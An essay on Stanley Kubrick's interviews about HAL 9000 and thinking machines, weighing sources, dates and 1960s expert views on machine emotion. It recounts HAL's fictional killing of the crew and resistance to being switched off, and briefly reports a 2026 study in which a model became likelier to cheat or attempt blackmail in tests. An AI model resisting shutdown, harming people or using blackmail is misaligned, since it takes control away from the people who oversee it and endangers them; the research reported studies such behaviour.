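# Stanley Kubrick's interviews on computers and thinking machines, 1965 to the 1970s

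## Kubrick, HAL and the interviews

Stanley Kubrick (1928–1999) was an American film director who grew up in the Bronx, worked as a photographer for *Look* magazine from the age of seventeen, and taught himself to make films. By the mid-1960s he had directed *Paths of Glory*, *Lolita* and the nuclear-war comedy *Dr. Strangelove*, and he was working in England. He wrote his next film, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with the science-fiction novelist Arthur C. Clarke, and it opened in April 1968. Its most talked-about character is a computer, HAL 9000. In some of the interviews he gave while making and promoting the film, Kubrick discussed computers that would reason, learn and perhaps feel. His remarks are short and scattered. Some were printed as he spoke them, and some after he had rewritten them.

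### HAL in the film

HAL appears in the middle part of *2001*, aboard the spaceship Discovery on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three other men are in hibernation. HAL runs the ship, watches the crew through cameras and talks with them in a mild, even voice. In a television interview that the astronauts watch over a meal, HAL says that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake. HAL also knows the reason for the voyage, which Bowman and Poole do not. Scientists have dug up a black slab that aliens left on the Moon. The slab sent a signal towards Jupiter, and the ship is following that signal.

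Early on, HAL plays chess with Poole. It announces a forced mate, and Poole glances at the board, takes HAL's word for it and resigns. A little later, HAL is asking Bowman what he thinks of the odd secrecy around the mission when it breaks off to report that a part in the antenna linking the ship to Earth will fail within 72 hours. Bowman goes out in a small pod and fetches the part. The two men test it and find nothing wrong. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail. Mission control then radios that, according to its own computer, a twin of HAL, HAL has made an error. HAL blames the discrepancy on human beings.

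Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod where HAL cannot hear them. They agree to disconnect HAL's higher functions if the part does not fail, leaving only the automatic systems running. HAL reads their lips through the window. When Poole goes outside to put the part back, HAL uses Poole's pod to attack him, and Poole drifts away with his air supply cut. Bowman takes another pod to recover him. While Bowman is gone, HAL switches off the life support of the three sleeping men, then refuses to let him back in. Bowman forces his way through an emergency airlock without a helmet, climbs into the computer's memory and pulls out its modules one at a time. HAL asks him to stop, tells him it is afraid, and ends by singing "Daisy Bell", slower and slower. A recorded briefing then tells Bowman for the first time what the voyage is for.

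Nobody in the film explains why HAL did all this. A trade article of the day, *Filming 2001* in the American Society of Cinematographers' magazine, offered only a joke about an "almost-human computer" that "ultimately goes off the neurotic deep end". Kubrick gave his own explanation in only some of the interviews.

### Bernstein and the *New Yorker*, 1965–66

Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who also wrote for *The New Yorker*, was the first of the interviewers. Clarke introduced him to Kubrick in New York, and the magazine ran his brief piece on the two collaborators, "Beyond the Stars", on 24 April 1965. Bernstein then proposed a full profile. He saw Kubrick in England more than once between the late summer of 1965 and the following spring, watched some of the filming, and lost most of the twenty-five games of chess they played. The profile, "How About a Little Game?", appeared on 12 November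 1966, and the website Scraps from the Loft reproduces it in full. It has only a few sentences on computers, about how the ship's computer would talk and play chess and about an expert Kubrick consulted. In nearly all of them, Bernstein relates what Kubrick said or thought without quoting him.

Even the quotations need some care. Unusually, they can be checked, because Kubrick insisted on recording the interviews on his own machine and about 77 minutes of tape survive. In a passage reproduced by Open Culture, Bernstein later recalled that when he used a taped line Kubrick disliked, Kubrick told him, "I will deny saying it anyway."

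The tape and the profile do not match word for word. In Bernstein's *Transcript of Kubrick interview with Jeremy Bernstein* (2017), Kubrick worries that some national leader might lose his head in a crisis, and speaks of "that panic that happens when suddenly all the lights go out". The magazine prints "the panic that suddenly arises when all the lights go out" and removes the false starts around it. Magazines ordinarily edit quotations this way, and the meaning is the same. But the profile also changes a fact. Kubrick says on the tape that he sold his first short film for about a hundred dollars less than it had cost him, and the profile makes it a hundred dollars more. Kubrick corrected the galley proofs, so the second version may well be his, and he later gave the same version to Gelmis. Kubrick therefore probably approved the quotations in the profile, but they are not always what he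 said on the tape.

Kubrick says nothing about HAL or machine intelligence on the tape itself. He talks about school, playing chess for quarters in Washington Square, his early films, nuclear strategy and Clarke's prose. When Bernstein asks whether *2001* is his most intellectually complicated picture, Kubrick says *Dr. Strangelove* was more complicated, because its characters argued about abstract ideas out loud.

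### When the tape was made

The transcript is dated 27 November 1966, and Hunt and Ulivieri's *Stanley Kubrick's Interviews*, the fullest list of his interviews, repeats that date. It cannot be right, because the profile draws on the taped conversation and had already been on sale for two weeks by then. According to Open Culture, Kubrick was correcting the proofs as early as April 1966. On the recording he gives the date only as "November 27", with no year.

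Details on the tape suggest that it was recorded in 1965. Kubrick compares the panic of a nuclear crisis to the lights going out "like you described in New York City", and New York had a blackout on 9 November 1965. He also says his two younger daughters are five and six. Vivian, the youngest, was born in August 1960, so she was five in November 1965 and six a year later.

The recording cannot all date from 27 November 1965, though. Near the end, Kubrick says he has already shot about eighty thousand feet of film, or nearly fifteen hours at the 5,400 feet an hour he quotes, and filming did not begin until 29 December 1965. He also says that he has edited nothing except for "slinging together that thing you saw". Bernstein's profile describes a visit to the set in March 1966, when he watched a short publicity reel of the best material so far. If that reel is the "thing", the last part of the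 tape dates from about that visit. The transcript marks many breaks in the recording, which fits a series of sessions. The first session was most likely on 27 November 1965, with later ones in early 1966, the last probably in March.

One exchange from the later part also shows how the two men worked. Kubrick says, "Let's get this quote," and dictates a comparison between the dead time on a film set and the time a chess player spends thinking during his opponent's move. In the profile, he makes the same comparison in his trailer, as if in passing.

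### Kloman, Kohler and eight hours for *BOOKS*, 1968

William Kloman's interview with Kubrick, *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?*, ran in *The New York Times* on 14 April 1968, less than two weeks after the film opened. Reviewers were divided, and people wanted HAL explained. The interview is in plain question-and-answer form, which makes it a better source for Kubrick's wording than the Bernstein profile. Most of it concerns life on other planets, myth and the limits of words. Kloman asks one question about HAL, and the reply contains Kubrick's first dated statement in these interviews on why a computer might have emotions.

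Charlie Kohler interviewed Kubrick at almost the same time, in an MGM conference room a few days after the premiere, but the interview did not appear until August, in the magazine *Eye*. (Hunt and Ulivieri list the outlet as *The East Village Eye*, a different paper that started in 1979.) Kohler's text keeps many hesitations of speech, such as "Gee, you know" and "Well, I mean", so it was probably polished less than the others. Kubrick says in it that the "ultra-intelligent machine" was the one really debatable prediction in the film. Asked why HAL rebels, he says that he does not like to interpret the story, and moves on to an anecdote about HAL's name.

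A third interview that spring shows how far Kubrick would go to control such conversations. The newspaper *BOOKS* got eight hours with him on condition that he could review and edit the transcript. According to Agel (1972), in *The Territorial Imperative of Stanley Kubrick*, he approved four comments, one of which was "I'd rather not discuss the film." The paper had set aside half of its front page, and it filled the space between the comments by repeating the statement that it had just spent eight hours interviewing Stanley Kubrick.

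### The *Playboy* interview, September 1968

Kubrick's best-known interview is with Eric Norden in Playboy (1968), held at Kubrick's house outside London. The intelligent machines he discusses there come from other worlds, whereas with Kloman, Kohler and Gelmis he talked about machines that people would soon build. He supposes that older civilisations may have progressed from biological species, "fragile shells for the mind at best", into "immortal machine entities", and that after many more ages they might leave matter behind and become beings of pure energy. Humans could not grasp their intelligence and would take them for gods. He had sketched the same sequence for Kloman in April, from animal to part-machine to all machine to energy. He also reports the theory that dolphins may be as intelligent as people in a way that people cannot understand, and he is disturbed by reports that the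 US Navy had been strapping live torpedoes to them. Open Culture's *In 1968, Stanley Kubrick Makes Predictions for 2001* (2014) picks out the interview's predictions about an end to old age, three-dimensional television and learning German in twenty minutes.

Kubrick's answers in the *Playboy* interview were probably written, or spoken and then revised with the sources at hand. They run to several paragraphs at a time and include a quotation from Jung, the conclusions of a 1960 report to NASA and two neat sentences from the physicist Freeman Dyson, which Kubrick introduces with "if I remember him correctly". Paul Schrader, then a critic, thought the interview confirmed his suspicion that the film was pretentious "or worse yet, a put-on", and he mocked Kubrick as the "leading pop metaphysician".

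### Gelmis, Walker and Ciment

Joseph Gelmis, the film critic of the Long Island newspaper *Newsday*, had the longest dealings with Kubrick over *2001*. They met in New York and London in 1968 and exchanged letters through 1969, and the resulting interview appeared in 1970 as a chapter of *The Film Director as Superstar*. In it, Kubrick gave Gelmis the explanation of HAL's breakdown that he had declined to give Kohler. He also used the phrase "machine entities" again, this time for beings with whom he said people would soon share the Earth.

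The *Playboy* and Gelmis interviews share other phrases. In both, the "God concept" is at the heart of the film, the slab on the Moon is a "cosmic burglar alarm", and advanced beings emerge from a "chrysalis". Kubrick had evidently settled on certain wording by 1968 and reused it, in conversation or on paper. Although the two texts agree closely, they should not count as independent evidence. They do show what he was content to have in print. The answer on HAL could date from as late as 1969, since Gelmis does not separate what Kubrick said from what he wrote.

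Gelmis spoke with Kubrick again in 1972, about *A Clockwork Orange*, and *Stanley Kubrick In conversation with Joseph Gelmis* is a nearly word-for-word transcript. According to its introduction, Kubrick regularly edited the transcripts of his interviews before he allowed publication, but Gelmis does not recall him editing this one. Kubrick rambles, repeats himself and at one point compares film-making to scoring a touchdown. HAL comes up once, as a machine with human feelings, in contrast to a person who has been given the machinery of a robot. The transcript does not label the speakers, but the order of the turns shows that Gelmis makes the comparison and Kubrick only finishes his sentence with the words "of a robot".

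Alexander Walker, film critic of the London *Evening Standard*, had been writing about Kubrick for years when he published *Stanley Kubrick Directs* in 1971. Hunt and Ulivieri date the conversations it draws on to 1970 and 1971. The book is a critical study, not an interview, so Kubrick's statements appear within Walker's argument, and readers need to check which words are Kubrick's. It includes his remarks on what people might owe to a machine they no longer understand.

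The last of the group is Michel Ciment, a French critic and university teacher who edited the film magazine *Positif*. He told Stuart (*In Conversation with Postif Editor Michel Ciment*) that he was on the list of people Kubrick approved for interviews about *A Clockwork Orange*. By Ciment's account, Kubrick distrusted the press because papers had printed interviews without his approval or attributed to him things he had not said, and he was more at ease with a scholar. Their first interviews appeared in *L'Express* in April 1972 and *Positif* that June, and others followed in 1976 and 1980 with *Barry Lyndon* and *The Shining*. All were first published in French. Kubrick revised the texts when Ciment collected them in his book *Kubrick*, and Hunt and Ulivieri mark each reprint as "edited by Kubrick". The English book therefore gives Kubrick's wording as he revised it some years after the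 earliest conversations.

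## A computer that talks and plays chess

Bernstein left three records of Kubrick from 1965 and 1966, and only the *New Yorker* profile mentions the film's computer. In *Beyond the Stars*, a short article from April 1965, Kubrick and Clarke talk about Homer, visitors from other planets and the number of stars in the galaxy, but not computers. On the 77-minute tape, the conversation comes closest to thinking machines when Bernstein says that a scientific project might spend up to a year "computing something out on machines" to check the structure of a spaceship.

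### The computer in the profile

The main passage on computers in the profile, which Scraps from the Loft reproduces, is half of a long sentence about the small details a film-maker has to decide when inventing the future. Kubrick had to settle what hats the hostesses on a rocket would wear (padded ones, in case they floated into the ceiling), what time the crew would keep (Eastern Standard, to suit Washington) and what a computer would sound like. Bernstein writes that many experts felt certain computers would learn to talk and to respond to spoken commands. The film's computer looks after the astronauts' food and medical care and plays chess with them on the way to Jupiter. Kubrick joked, "Maybe it ought to sound like Jackie Mason," referring to a rabbi turned stand-up comedian with a strong Yiddish accent.

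The computer came up again when Bernstein visited the set in March 1966. Kubrick was filming inside the centrifuge, a rotating wheel 38 feet across that served as the crew's living quarters, and Keir Dullea, who played Bowman, was lying in one of the hibernation berths. Kubrick told him to wake up without yawning or rubbing his eyes. Kubrick then played what Bernstein calls "the part of the solicitous computer", wishing him good morning and asking what he wanted for breakfast. Dullea asked for bacon and eggs. They went through it four or five times. Kubrick explained afterwards that he had hired an English actor to read the computer's lines in the serious scenes, so that Dullea and Gary Lockwood, who played Poole, would have something more professional to act against.

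Bernstein never names the computer or suggests that it will go wrong, though he may well have known that it would. On the tape, Kubrick mentions that Bernstein has read the script and tells him that "you shouldn't really try to refer to the story". It is not clear from the tape which draft Bernstein had read. But Abrams (2017), in *What was HAL?*, a study of the papers in the Stanley Kubrick Archive, finds HAL called "neurotic" and a "hypochondriac" in drafts and notes, some of them from the winter of 1965–66. One of these scripts, which Abrams thinks Kubrick wrote mostly alone, describes HAL as more than a machine: "mentally and emotionally he is a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure". This describes a fictional character, so it is weak evidence of what Kubrick expected from real computers. The drafts do, however, make it likely that the profile leaves out HAL's troubles because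 Kubrick wanted to keep the plot secret.

### IBM and the "psychotic computer"

Kubrick was less guarded in his letters to Roger Caras, the vice-president of his production company, who dealt with the firms that lent the film equipment and advice. IBM was the most important of these firms for the computer scenes. Abrams reports that Frederick Ordway, the film's scientific adviser, wrote to Caras in August 1965 that Kubrick wanted something less complex than IBM had presented. Kubrick needed a computer room with input and output devices that the actors could use in action sequences. "Stanley emphasizes hard-ware, hardware, hardware," Ordway wrote, adding that the story had just gone through some major changes.

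A month later, on 22 September 1965, Kubrick told Caras in a memo that he was "badly in need of a mad computer expert" who could advise on dialogue and jargon, and wondered whether IBM could lend him someone in England part-time. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* prints the memo. By "mad", Kubrick probably meant only an enthusiast who was willing to speculate, since he also asked for someone with "his eye on the future of computers", as opposed to a "stick-in-the-mud". Abrams, however, thinks such a figure sounds like Dr. Strangelove, the ex-Nazi scientist of Kubrick's previous film.

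On 31 August 1966 Kubrick asked Caras whether IBM realised that a main theme of the story was "a psychotic computer". He did not want to get anyone into trouble or leave IBM feeling swindled. Caras replied on 13 September in a letter, quoted by Abrams, about "IBM and the nervous computer". Caras said he had explained the script change to IBM some time before. To be certain, he had also telephoned the company's director of public relations and told him that HAL "actually causes human deaths". IBM had no objection, provided that the film did not link its name with the equipment failure. Citing a later book on Kubrick, Abrams adds that IBM had its logos taken off the ship's instrument panels and advised its employees not to see the film.

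The profile, which describes the computer taking orders for breakfast, came out in *The New Yorker* that November. By then IBM had known for at least two months that the same computer kills people in the story. On this subject the profile is a poor guide to what Kubrick was thinking. The memos are better evidence, because he had no audience to impress and a practical reason to be clear, but they are very short. "Psychotic" describes HAL's behavior, and Kubrick does not explain to Caras what causes it.

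Many people have taken HAL's name as a dig at IBM, since each letter comes just before the matching letter of "IBM" in the alphabet. Kubrick and Clarke both denied it. BFI notes that in Clarke's novel the name is short for "Heuristic ALgorithmic", after two ways of solving problems, by rule of thumb and by fixed procedure. Abrams suspects that the denial was misdirection, and cites Leonard Wheat's calculation that the odds against a coincidence were 8,788 to 1. That is half the number of possible three-letter combinations, so Wheat treated every combination as equally likely. But HAL is also an ordinary man's name, and a writer who wanted a friendly-sounding computer would be much more likely to choose it than most other combinations. Kubrick also worried about upsetting IBM, which is slight evidence against a deliberate insult, although he had plenty of time to change the name and kept it.

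### What Marvin Minsky told him

Kubrick did find an expert who was thinking about the future, Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a founder of artificial intelligence research. Bernstein reports that Minsky was then building a robot that could catch a ball. According to the profile, Kubrick wanted to find out whether the things he planned to have his computers do were likely by 2001, and "he was pleased to find out that they were". Bernstein does not quote either man or specify which abilities Kubrick asked about.

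Minsky gave his own account in January 2011, in a filmed interview, Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*. As he remembered it, Kubrick turned up one day to ask about computer graphics. He was touring the places that had them and hoped to use them to make much of the film. He later decided that animators could do better, and they drew the displays on the ship's screens by hand. Kubrick was also intrigued by artificial intelligence and invited Minsky to the studio. There Kubrick proposed a game of chess, which Minsky declined because he had not played very well in the past. Kubrick told him almost nothing about the plot. The main example Minsky could recall was Kubrick asking whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. He answered that their voices would be very good and nicely articulated, "but I doubt that they'll understand what they're saying very well".

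The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because HAL has to understand conversation, the ability that Minsky doubted. A good voice would be enough to take a breakfast order, but HAL also discusses the secrecy around the mission, makes excuses and pleads for its life. Kubrick may have been encouraged by the first half of Minsky's answer and passed over the second. He may also have asked about several abilities and heard encouraging answers about most of them, in which case Bernstein's sentence fairly summarizes a longer talk.

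Minsky's memory could also be at fault. He was speaking some 45 years later and remarked that his forecast had come true, and people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. But he was there, whereas Bernstein, as far as the profile shows, had only Kubrick's word. The profile is therefore good evidence that Kubrick wanted a scientist's approval for his computer and believed he had it, but neither source is strong evidence of what Minsky thought in the 1960s.

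### Finding a voice

The Jackie Mason joke was about a real difficulty, which Kubrick took a long time to solve. The computer was originally called Athena, after the Greek goddess of wisdom, and Abrams writes that it was to have a woman's voice. On 4 October 1965, Kubrick told Caras that he accepted the criticism of the name and planned to change it. He does not seem to have explained why he also gave up the woman's voice. Walker guessed that it would have added a misleading hint of sex to the computer's dealings with the astronauts.

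When Bernstein visited, Kubrick planned to dub in an American accent. He recorded the American actor Martin Balsam, then replaced him with a Canadian, Douglas Rain. When Gelmis asked about the change, Kubrick said that they had some difficulty deciding what HAL should sound like. Balsam "just sounded a little bit too colloquially American", and Rain had the "bland mid-Atlantic accent" that suited the part. The biographer Vincent LoBrutto, whom Abrams cites, adds that Balsam was too emotional. That would mean Kubrick deliberately took feeling out of the voice, but the only reason he gave Gelmis was the accent.

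Abrams also cites the fact that Balsam and Mason were both Jewish as one of several signs that audiences can take HAL as Jewish. The voice is weak evidence for this, since the Mason remark was a joke and Kubrick turned Balsam down. Other critics thought they heard a homosexual undertone in Rain's delivery. Kubrick told Gelmis that he had not intended one, that HAL was a "straight" computer, and that finding such things everywhere had become "something of a parlor game".

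### Chess

In the 1960s, researchers treated chess as one of the main tests of whether a machine could think, and Kubrick was a good amateur player. His father taught him the game when he was twelve. On the tape, he tells Bernstein that he began to play seriously at about seventeen, when he joined the Marshall Chess Club in New York. He won its B tournament and finished around the middle of an A tournament, though he notes that the club championship ranked above both. In the early 1950s, while waiting for answers about film projects, he played in Washington Square from noon until midnight, making two or three dollars a day. He denied being a hustler, because he never pretended to be a bad player.

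Kubrick ranked himself about fifth among the regulars, level with a friend. The best of them, Arthur Feldman, gave him odds of "pawn and move", meaning Feldman started a pawn short and let Kubrick go first, and their games then came out about even. Kubrick thought he could give the same odds to Duval, a professional whom Bernstein was proud of nearly matching. In *Playing Chess With Kubrick*, a later memoir in The New York Review of Books, Bernstein recalls his shock when Kubrick dismissed Duval as a "patzer", a weak player who thinks he is strong.

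Kubrick's remarks about the value of chess all concern human players. He compared the waits on a film set with waiting for an opponent's move, and he told Bernstein that chess had sharpened his memory and his gift for organisation. In a widely quoted passage, he says chess teaches a director to control the first excitement when something looks good and to stay just as objective when in trouble. "It trains you to think before grabbing," he says. No Film School's *Stanley Kubrick Explains How Chess Can Make You a Better Director* (2017) attributes this passage to the 1968 *Playboy* interview, but it comes from Ciment's interview about *The Shining*. None of these remarks compares a human player with a computer or suggests that Kubrick had a theory of how a machine would play.

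Real chess programs still played badly. Five months before the profile appeared, *The New Yorker* ran a mocking piece about them by Jacob Brackman, and Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game* reprints part of it. Brackman recalled a 1957 talk in which Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, said that machines could already think, learn and create, and predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. With a year left before Simon's deadline, a highly publicised program had just lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

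Brackman took his explanation from Hubert Dreyfus, a professor at MIT. A program had to count out the possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. If each side has about thirty legal moves, looking ahead two moves by each player means checking 810,000 lines of play (30 × 30 × 30 × 30). A human player's attention goes straight to the part of the board that looks promising, and Dreyfus argued that computers had no such vague sense of where to look. Programs had done better at checkers, which has far fewer possibilities, and one had beaten a former champion from Connecticut. The defeat by a ten-year-old was real, but neither Brackman, who wrote to ridicule the optimists, nor Dreyfus, their leading critic, was neutral.

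HAL's easy win over Poole was therefore a prediction, and the film gives no hint of how a computer might get that good. Abrams traces the moves to a 1910 game between two men named Roesch and Schlage, with HAL playing Schlage's side. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and an ordinary phone can now run a program that no human can beat. The New York Review of Books piece credits Kubrick and Clarke with predicting Kasparov's defeat "in a sense", though Simon had made the prediction earlier and explicitly. Unlike HAL, which could also talk, Deep Blue could only play chess.

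### The conversations with Ciment

Kubrick's talks with Ciment went on for much longer than any of the others but contain very little about computers. According to Hunt's *voix nue* (2011), Ciment recorded him in 1975, 1980 and 1987, and French radio broadcast extracts in 2011. Open Culture's guide to the broadcasts, *Stanley Kubrick Talks Cinema, Chess, ESP, Vietnam & His Cat*, includes chess among the topics but not computers. The interview about *A Clockwork Orange*, reprinted in Mikulec's *'A Clockwork Orange'*, does not mention chess, computers or HAL. In it, Kubrick says that modern science is dangerous because it has given people the power to destroy themselves before they know how to handle it. He also says that nobody can control science and that politicians are not qualified to try, and he gives the first atomic bomb test as an example.

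In *Kubrick on Barry Lyndon*, his interview with Ciment, Kubrick gives HAL's lip-reading, one of the computer's most impressive abilities, as an example of a lucky accident. He needed a way for HAL to discover the astronauts' plan without making them careless enough to discuss it where HAL could hear. The layout of the set suggested lip-reading, because HAL's lens was in plain view through the pod's window, about fifteen feet away. Kubrick does not mention any expert's forecast in explaining the idea.

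In the same interview, Kubrick says he had always found it difficult to discuss his films and preferred to talk about the background to a story, because that often let him avoid questions like "What does it mean?" With *Dr. Strangelove* he could talk about accidental war, and the first subject he names for *2001* is "ultra-intelligent computers".

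## Emotions in machines and HAL's breakdown

Gelmis asked Kubrick why the computer in *2001* was more emotional than the human beings. Some critics had complained about this because they found HAL interesting and the astronauts dull. Kubrick replied that HAL was the central character of that part of the film. HAL took all the initiative and caused all the problems, so if it had been a man, everyone would have seen that he had the best part. Kubrick thought the astronauts reacted realistically. He then turned to real computers and gave his fullest argument in these interviews about machine emotion.

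### The argument to Gelmis

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People will soon share the world with machines that are as intelligent as they are, or more so.
2. A computer that is more intelligent than a person and can learn by experience will inevitably develop an equivalent range of emotional reactions: "fear, love, hate, envy, etc."
3. Such a machine could eventually become as incomprehensible as a human being.
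4. It could also have a nervous breakdown. HAL had one because "he could not accept evidence of his own fallibility".

Kubrick presents steps 3 and 4 as possibilities but step 2 as inevitable, and his only support for step 2 is that "most advanced computer theorists" believe it. He does not explain how learning would lead a machine to feel envy.

Kubrick's argument requires experience to give a machine the capacity for fear. Learning by experience, meaning that a machine's behaviour changes through what happens to it, does not obviously do this. The inference is tempting because people's fears and attachments do depend heavily on what has happened to them. A child who has been bitten by a dog may be afraid of dogs for years, but the child could already feel fear before the bite and only learned from it what to be afraid of.

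HAL could break down just as Kubrick describes if its makers gave it emotions on purpose, even if other intelligent machines had none. Only his claim about real computers requires emotions to be "inevitable" in intelligent machines.

### Emotions as equipment

He had been more cautious in April 1968. Kloman asked him whether men were becoming more like computers as computers became more like men. Kubrick said that "unfortunately" they were not, because people were still driven by the primitive instincts they started with. He said HAL "is programed with emotions" because most advanced computer technologists felt that emotions "may be a part of their equipment" once computers were more intelligent than men. He suggested that emotions might serve as "a useful short-cut to forming attitudes".

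Kubrick did not elaborate, but the idea makes sense. An animal that has been burned keeps away from fire because it is afraid, without working out the danger each time. A machine with something similar could decide quickly for or against something without calculating all the consequences. An engineer might decide that emotion was worth including for the effort it saved.

If emotions are equipment that engineers install, and they make a machine unreliable, its builders can leave them out of the next model. In the account Kubrick gave Gelmis, however, emotions develop by themselves, and builders could avoid them only by making a machine that was less intelligent or could not learn. The two interviews therefore disagree about how likely emotions are and how much control people would have over them.

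In the television programme that the astronauts watch in the film, Bowman tells the interviewer that HAL acts as if it has genuine emotions, and that its makers programmed it that way to make it easier for people to talk to. He says nobody can truthfully answer whether the feelings are real. On this account, the makers built in only the signs of emotion, such as a warm tone and expressions of concern, and HAL might feel nothing.

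It is not clear why "may be" became "inevitable". Kubrick may have grown more confident, or he may have wanted to answer the critics more firmly. He probably chose the stronger word deliberately, because the Gelmis text was based partly on letters and he usually revised his interviews.

### What the experts had said

In both interviews Kubrick supports the point by appealing to expert opinion, and he makes a similar appeal in a remark to Kohler. He told Kohler that space experts agreed about space stations and lunar bases, and he claimed "a prevailing consensus among the computer experts" for the more debatable idea of an ultra-intelligent machine. He doesn't mention emotions there. The consensus he reports seems to be that such a machine was reasonable to show in 2001, which is a different claim from the one he made to Gelmis. His phrase to Gelmis, "most advanced computer theorists", can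 mean either the majority of advanced theorists or only the few most advanced ones.

The term "ultra-intelligent machine" comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined it as a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because that work includes designing machines, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

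Good also expected the machine to learn by experience. It would probably contain a huge network of artificial neurons, and its instructors would teach it much as people teach a child, by "positive and negative reinforcement", strengthening the connections that led to success. Good treats Kubrick's second step as an open question, although one would expect to find it here if it were common knowledge among theorists. He lists "whether a machine could feel pain" among the ethical problems, and thinks the question especially pressing if the artificial neurons are chemical. Evidently he did not think reinforcement settled it. He also mentions a story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and answers that this would be no great obstacle "even if machines can be egotistical". When he writes of fear and love, he means people's feelings about the machines.

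In 1966 Kubrick's team interviewed 21 scientists and other experts, mostly about life on other planets, for a ten-minute black-and-white prologue to the film. Kubrick dropped the prologue after the first screening for MGM's executives. Scraps from the Loft reproduces the transcripts from a 1970 book. Several touch on machines, and the experts' views vary a good deal.

Frederick Durant, of the Smithsonian's air and space museum, came closest to Kubrick's view. He could imagine advanced machines feeling pain and pleasure. If designers saw some value in counterparts of human emotions and built them in, he thought it reasonable to expect machines to become upset or "have neuroses as man does today". Some might even need rest periods. But all of this depended on the designers' choice, and Durant pointed out that engineers could instead try to build something without human weaknesses. Kubrick told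 Kloman something very similar two years later, and may have got the idea from Durant.

Gerald Feinberg, a physicist at Columbia University, thought machines were "unmotivated, even if they are superintelligent", and that people would have to supply their motives from outside. He expected machines to have mental diseases of some kind, but suspected these would be easier to treat than human ones, perhaps with one computer acting as psychiatrist to another. Freeman Dyson doubted that electronic machinery would ever resemble a human mind, though he thought machines made of biological materials might.

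Good was among the 21. *2001*, a newspaper article by Barnes written when a book of the transcripts was about to appear, reports that Good had suggested that computers might have personality traits. Almost forty years later, Good stood by this and offered his own computer as evidence. He said that Windows 98 told lies and often forced him to shut it down improperly: "Such behaviour in a human would be called neurotic." His remark is a joke about behaviour, and "might" is again much weaker than "inevitable".

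Durant, Feinberg and Dyson were not computer theorists, so Kubrick may have had other people in mind, the obvious candidate being Marvin Minsky, whom he consulted. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky wrote that the real question was whether machines could be intelligent without emotions, which comes close to Kubrick's premise. But that was eighteen years after the film, and Minsky remembered a question about speech from their talks. Other specialists of the period were far from agreed. The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in *The Imitation of Man by Machine* (1963) that human thinking differed from a computer's partly because it was bound up with emotions, which computers lacked. Some experts shared Kubrick's idea that machines might have emotions, but there is very little evidence of a consensus that they must.

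### Would a learning machine need emotions?

The best argument for Kubrick's premise appeared while he was finishing the film. Herbert Simon, whose forecast about computer chess had gone wrong, responded to Neisser's challenge in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). Simon started from a mind that has many needs but can attend to only one or a few things at once. Such a mind can be so absorbed in one task that it misses a danger. It therefore needs a way to stop working on a goal once the result is good enough, and a way for urgent events to interrupt it. In people, Simon argued, emotion does the interrupting. A loud noise or a sudden threat draws a person's attention away from the current task and puts something else first. Learning changes which events can interrupt a person's thinking.

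HAL is the kind of machine Simon describes. It runs the ship, looks after the crew and protects the mission in a place where a fault can kill people within minutes. To do this, a computer would need a system of priorities and alarms that changes with experience. If fear is defined by this function, HAL could hardly operate without something like fear.

Simon's argument shows that a machine needs a way to change its priorities, but engineers can provide that with a ranked list of warnings, and a smoke alarm interrupts people without being afraid. Kubrick's critics would dispute whether fear is anything more than that. The argument also covers Kubrick's list of emotions unevenly. Envy, love and hate make sense in animals that raise young, form alliances and compete for mates. A computer has no such history, and it has no reason to care about rivals unless someone gives it one. Feinberg's remark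 about motives applies here. Programs that learn have not developed these emotions on their own either. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person, and nothing about its play requires hatred of the opponent. It shows that a program can learn a great deal from experience without the emotions on Kubrick's list, although it is a narrow system and so does not refute a claim about machines that surpass people in general.

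Research on language models, the programs behind chatbots, complicates the choice between emotions that engineers build in and emotions that arise by themselves. In *Assessing and Alleviating State Anxiety in Large Language Models*, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. Its score rose from about 31 to 68 after it read accounts of traumatic events, then fell to about 44 after relaxation exercises. Such answers may be mere imitation, but Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports patterns of activity inside one of the company's own models that correspond to emotions such as fear and desperation. When researchers artificially strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to cheat or attempt blackmail in tests. Neither study shows that a model feels anything,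 but nobody wrote these patterns into the program, which gives some support to the Gelmis version. However, the model learned them largely from human writing, so they are poor evidence that any intelligent learner would develop them.

### A machine that cannot be wrong

Kubrick's diagnosis of HAL fits what happens on screen. HAL boasts of a perfect record, and when a twin computer contradicts it, HAL blames human beings. Shmoop's *HAL (Douglas Rain)* quotes mission control describing its results as only "preliminary findings", but HAL will not consider that the part might be sound.

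An illustration shows what it means to be unable to accept such evidence. The figures are invented and come from neither Kubrick nor the film. Suppose that a machine reports a faulty part and puts the chance that it has made an error at 1%. Its twin then disagrees. The twin is 95% likely to disagree if the machine has erred, and 2% likely to disagree if it has not. In 10,000 such cases the machine would be wrong 100 times, and the twin would disagree in 95 of them. The machine would be right 9,900 times, and the twin would disagree in 198 of those. Of the 293 disagreements, 95 involve a real error, or about 32%:

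(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32

The machine should now be much less confident, though it is still more likely to be right than wrong. HAL's suggestion to put the part back and see whether it fails would be quite sensible at this point. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would raise the chance that the machine is wrong to about 96%.

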